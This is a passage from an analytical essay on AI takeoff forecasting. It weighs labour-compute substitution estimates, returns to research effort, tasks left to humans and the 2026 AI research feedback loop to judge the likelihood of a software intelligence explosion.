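| Median of a Twitter poll | 10 times the computing power | 1.2–2× | 0.08–0.30 |
| Median of six AI safety researchers | A tenth of the computing power | 0.6× | 0.22 |

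Douglas's answer and the middle answer on labour add up to 0.94, so doubling both inputs would nearly double the speed, as the economists' formula assumes. The polls give a much lower total, probably because the people who answered them do less compute-intensive work.

The exponent for labour is less certain than it appears, because the copies speed up only software, while computing power grows at its old pace. If software normally accounts for half of AI progress, as in Forethought's own model, software must improve nine times as fast for overall progress to be five times as fast. The exponents then range from 0.16 to 0.54.

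The exponent is also an average over a 900-fold increase in labour. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, the first doubling of labour makes progress 38% faster, while the last doubling, from 450 to 900 times, adds only 5%. An exponent of 0.24 would understate the gain from a company's first AI researchers and overstate the gain from those it adds when it already has many.

The uncorrected middle answer of 5 fits a ρ of about −0.4, the figure for manufacturing. The corrected answer of 9, for software alone, fits about −0.2. The weight α matters too, although Davidson treats it as less important. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling on the speedup at a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8, and 900 times the labour speeds research up only about 4 times. The researchers' answers are therefore compatible with quite different values of ρ, and guesses made in conversation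 by five people are not enough to determine which is right.

### Returns to research effort

A fivefold speedup happens once, so progress will keep accelerating only if each software improvement adds labour faster than ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same machines can then run two researchers, and later four.

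| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed if progress fizzles | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed if progress explodes | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The explosion happens because the number of papers needed grows by only half each time, while the workforce doubles. In the toy model, progress becomes infinite after eight months, though physical limits would prevent this.

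Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings speed up only when r is above 1. Each takes 35% more time than the last when r is 0.7, and 37% less when r is 3. The AI Futures Project's model has an equivalent ratio, which is about 0.8 under Lifland's median settings from December 2025.

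Historical data give values on both sides of the tipping point. Epoch AI's central estimates, which Eth and Davidson use, are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for computer vision (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4). Eth and Davidson raised these figures to a best guess of 1 to 4 to allow for improvements that the data miss, such as better fine-tuning and entirely new abilities. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all the historical improvements while computing power was growing. Both adjustments are judgements, and the second makes an explosion look possible rather than likely.

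The joint paper of September 2026 relies on newer estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The central values of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. The joint paper puts them into an equation for software quality A and research labour E:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

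The speed of research is proportional to labour raised to the power λ, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes about 4.5 months, as it does today, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as it is now.

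The researchers' answers fit this equation badly. λ is the same kind of exponent as the one from the interviews, so the two can be compared. With λ at 1.40, 900 times the labour would make progress almost 14,000 times as fast, but nobody Forethought interviewed estimated a speed-up of more than 20 times. The joint paper leaves computing power out of the equation and warns that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that λ includes some of the effect of computing power, which grew alongside the number of researchers.

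A lower λ doesn't by itself bring r below 1, since the historical record mainly fixes the ratio of λ to β, but it does make acceleration much weaker. If λ is 0.24, the figure from the interviews, and r stays at 1.39, the ratio of the joint paper's averages, each doubling would take about 95% as long as the last. A tenfold acceleration would then need about 50 doublings instead of nine. Software would have to become a million billion times better, and r would probably fall below 1 long before that. Someone can therefore accept that r is above 1 today and believe Forethought's researchers without expecting an explosion.

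Computing power may also lower r itself. According to an automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's article, treating computing power as two-thirds of the research input cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1. That summary is weak evidence, but the result makes sense, because if labour is a third of the input, multiplying labour alone should yield roughly a third of the return.

### Tasks that stay with people

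The calculation so far assumes that the copies do all the work. If people keep even a little of it, their share limits how much the total labour can grow, by the same arithmetic as in the attention project. The table below assumes that AI does its part 900 times as fast, and converts the result into a speed of progress using the interviews' middle exponent of 0.24.

| Share of the original labour left to people | Research labour multiplied by | Speed of AI progress |
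|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 5.0× |
| 1% | 90 | 2.9× |
| 5% | 20 | 2.0× |
| 10% | 10 | 1.7× |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.2× |

Automating the last 1% of the work adds more speed than cutting people's share from 40% to 1%. Eth and Davidson point out that people could concentrate on whatever AI can't do, but the table already assumes they spend all their time on it. The table doesn't account for doing more of the automated work to compensate, which would make the limit less strict.

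The models treat these last tasks differently. Eth and Davidson begin their main analysis after all of them have been automated, so their value of r doesn't measure how long that will take. Cunningham and colleagues keep human labour as an input, and they mention a "lack of taste" as one reason why better AI might help research less and less. Most of the interviewees' doubts are about the period before the last tasks are automated, so an interviewee who expects AI to struggle with research taste for ten years could still agree with every number in Eth and Davidson's report.

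Some evidence suggests that AI is starting to do these tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. But these were decisions about the next steps in a project, a smaller task than choosing the project.

Cunningham and colleagues also show how AI could cause a burst of rapid progress that then stops. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency A is given by

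1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If one process uses 1 of 2 units of computing, making it ten times as efficient cuts the total to 1.1 units, a gain of 1.8 times. Making it a million times as efficient raises the gain to only about 2 times. Some processes also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can at most double in speed.

They expect the biggest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. The attention project involves both kinds of work. A company's AI agents could repeatedly make its code much more efficient without giving it a better idea of which attention method to use in its next large model.

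### Replies to the compute objection

Davidson accepts that a shortage of computing power is the best objection to a software-only explosion, but thinks the usual estimates of ρ exaggerate it. He argues that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve, and in his essay for Forethought he also criticises the data behind the estimates. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. This is a strong reason to distrust any value of ρ, his own as much as −0.4.

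He also notes that long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero than short-run ones. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that firms gradually invent methods that suit whatever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory within days or weeks. They could certainly rewrite its plans that quickly, but they would need experiments to find out which low-compute methods work, so the same shortage of compute that the reorganisation was meant to solve might slow it down.

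A better argument is that the economic estimates measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter ones. The interviews don't cover smarter workers either, because Forethought's copies were no smarter than the staff they replaced. But the argument depends on AI acquiring excellent research taste, which many interviewees doubt it will have soon.

Davidson also considers a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, partly because of what AI researchers have told him they could do with abundant labour. Yet four of the five people Forethought interviewed gave overall speedups of 10 or less. Their answers don't contradict his view, because the interviewees were judging the effect of 900 times the labour rather than an unlimited amount, but they give it little support.

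Eth and Davidson add that small experiments can replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This is good evidence that companies can forecast how a settled training recipe will perform at scale, but much weaker evidence that small runs can identify the best of several new recipes, which MiniMax found difficult with attention.

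They have a similar answer to the problem of long training runs. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company in a hurry could make its next run a third as long and still use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. This works only as long as efficiency keeps improving.

Better algorithms might not keep making AI more capable if they depend on bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which AI capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes AI ten times as capable, but raising it further has no effect unless T also rises. The real relationship is surely less rigid, but they consider it established that past algorithmic improvements helped more at larger scales of computing power. Forecasts that assume the historical trend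 would continue on fixed hardware are therefore probably too optimistic.

Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0 and concludes that computing power probably won't matter much until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This looks optimistic under his own formula, in which 900 times the labour gives a speedup of only 10 when ρ is −0.2 and 30 when it is 0. He defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year on the same hardware, and puts the chance of one despite the shortage of computing power at 10–40%, in an essay he calls a rough note. The replies show that figures from manufacturing can't rule out an explosion, but they give much weaker support for the claim that one is likely.

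### How strong the loop is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's own contribution is already enough to keep progress accelerating if nobody adds staff or chips. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and multiply three quantities:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs, which they put at 1 because each has roughly tripled every year;
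- the extra research effort that one more point on the index brings, which nobody has measured;
- the points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7, which they put at 6.5.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so each point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. To estimate the current gain per point, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported for Mythos Preview as the later benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The table also includes the lower gains in value from METR's survey of technical workers.

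| Total gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (1 is self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (low end of METR's survey) | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2× (high end of METR's survey) | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4× (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 0.56 |
| 11.7× (gain needed) | 17% | 1.00 |

The last row shows 17% instead of 15% because of compounding. The joint paper bases its statement that AI has not yet raised productivity enough for an explosion on this calculation, which Cunningham and colleagues call very rough. Staff probably overestimate their gains, and people's labour is only part of what goes into research. Correcting for either would lower the result.

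Other corrections could raise the loop's strength. The figure for algorithmic efficiency covers only the first stage of training, and one estimate they cite puts improvement across all stages at tenfold a year. Using that estimate doubles the return to research and raises the strength from 0.56 to about 1.2, so the staff's fourfold gain would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than before, the return on them is lower. The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is plausible, though it depends on which of several uncertain growth rates one picks.

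The twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees claimed in October 2026 is almost exactly the amount needed over 16 points. However, METR gave the employee polls very little weight, and the internal model they concerned probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more than the last, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

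A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. If staff and chips keep growing at the old pace, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by at least 1/(1 − s), which is about 2.3 when s = 0.56. METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast therefore doesn't prove that an explosion has begun.

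To improve the estimates, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. This would be cheap and would reach the people who divide up the budget. But their answers about doubling would help little in estimating ρ. With equal weights, twice the researchers would make progress 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0, 1.38 if it is −0.4 and 1.33 if it is −1, and no manager can guess that precisely. With 900 times the labour, progress would be 30, 4.8 and 2 times as fast for the same values of ρ, so Forethought's question, though unrealistic, distinguishes them far better.
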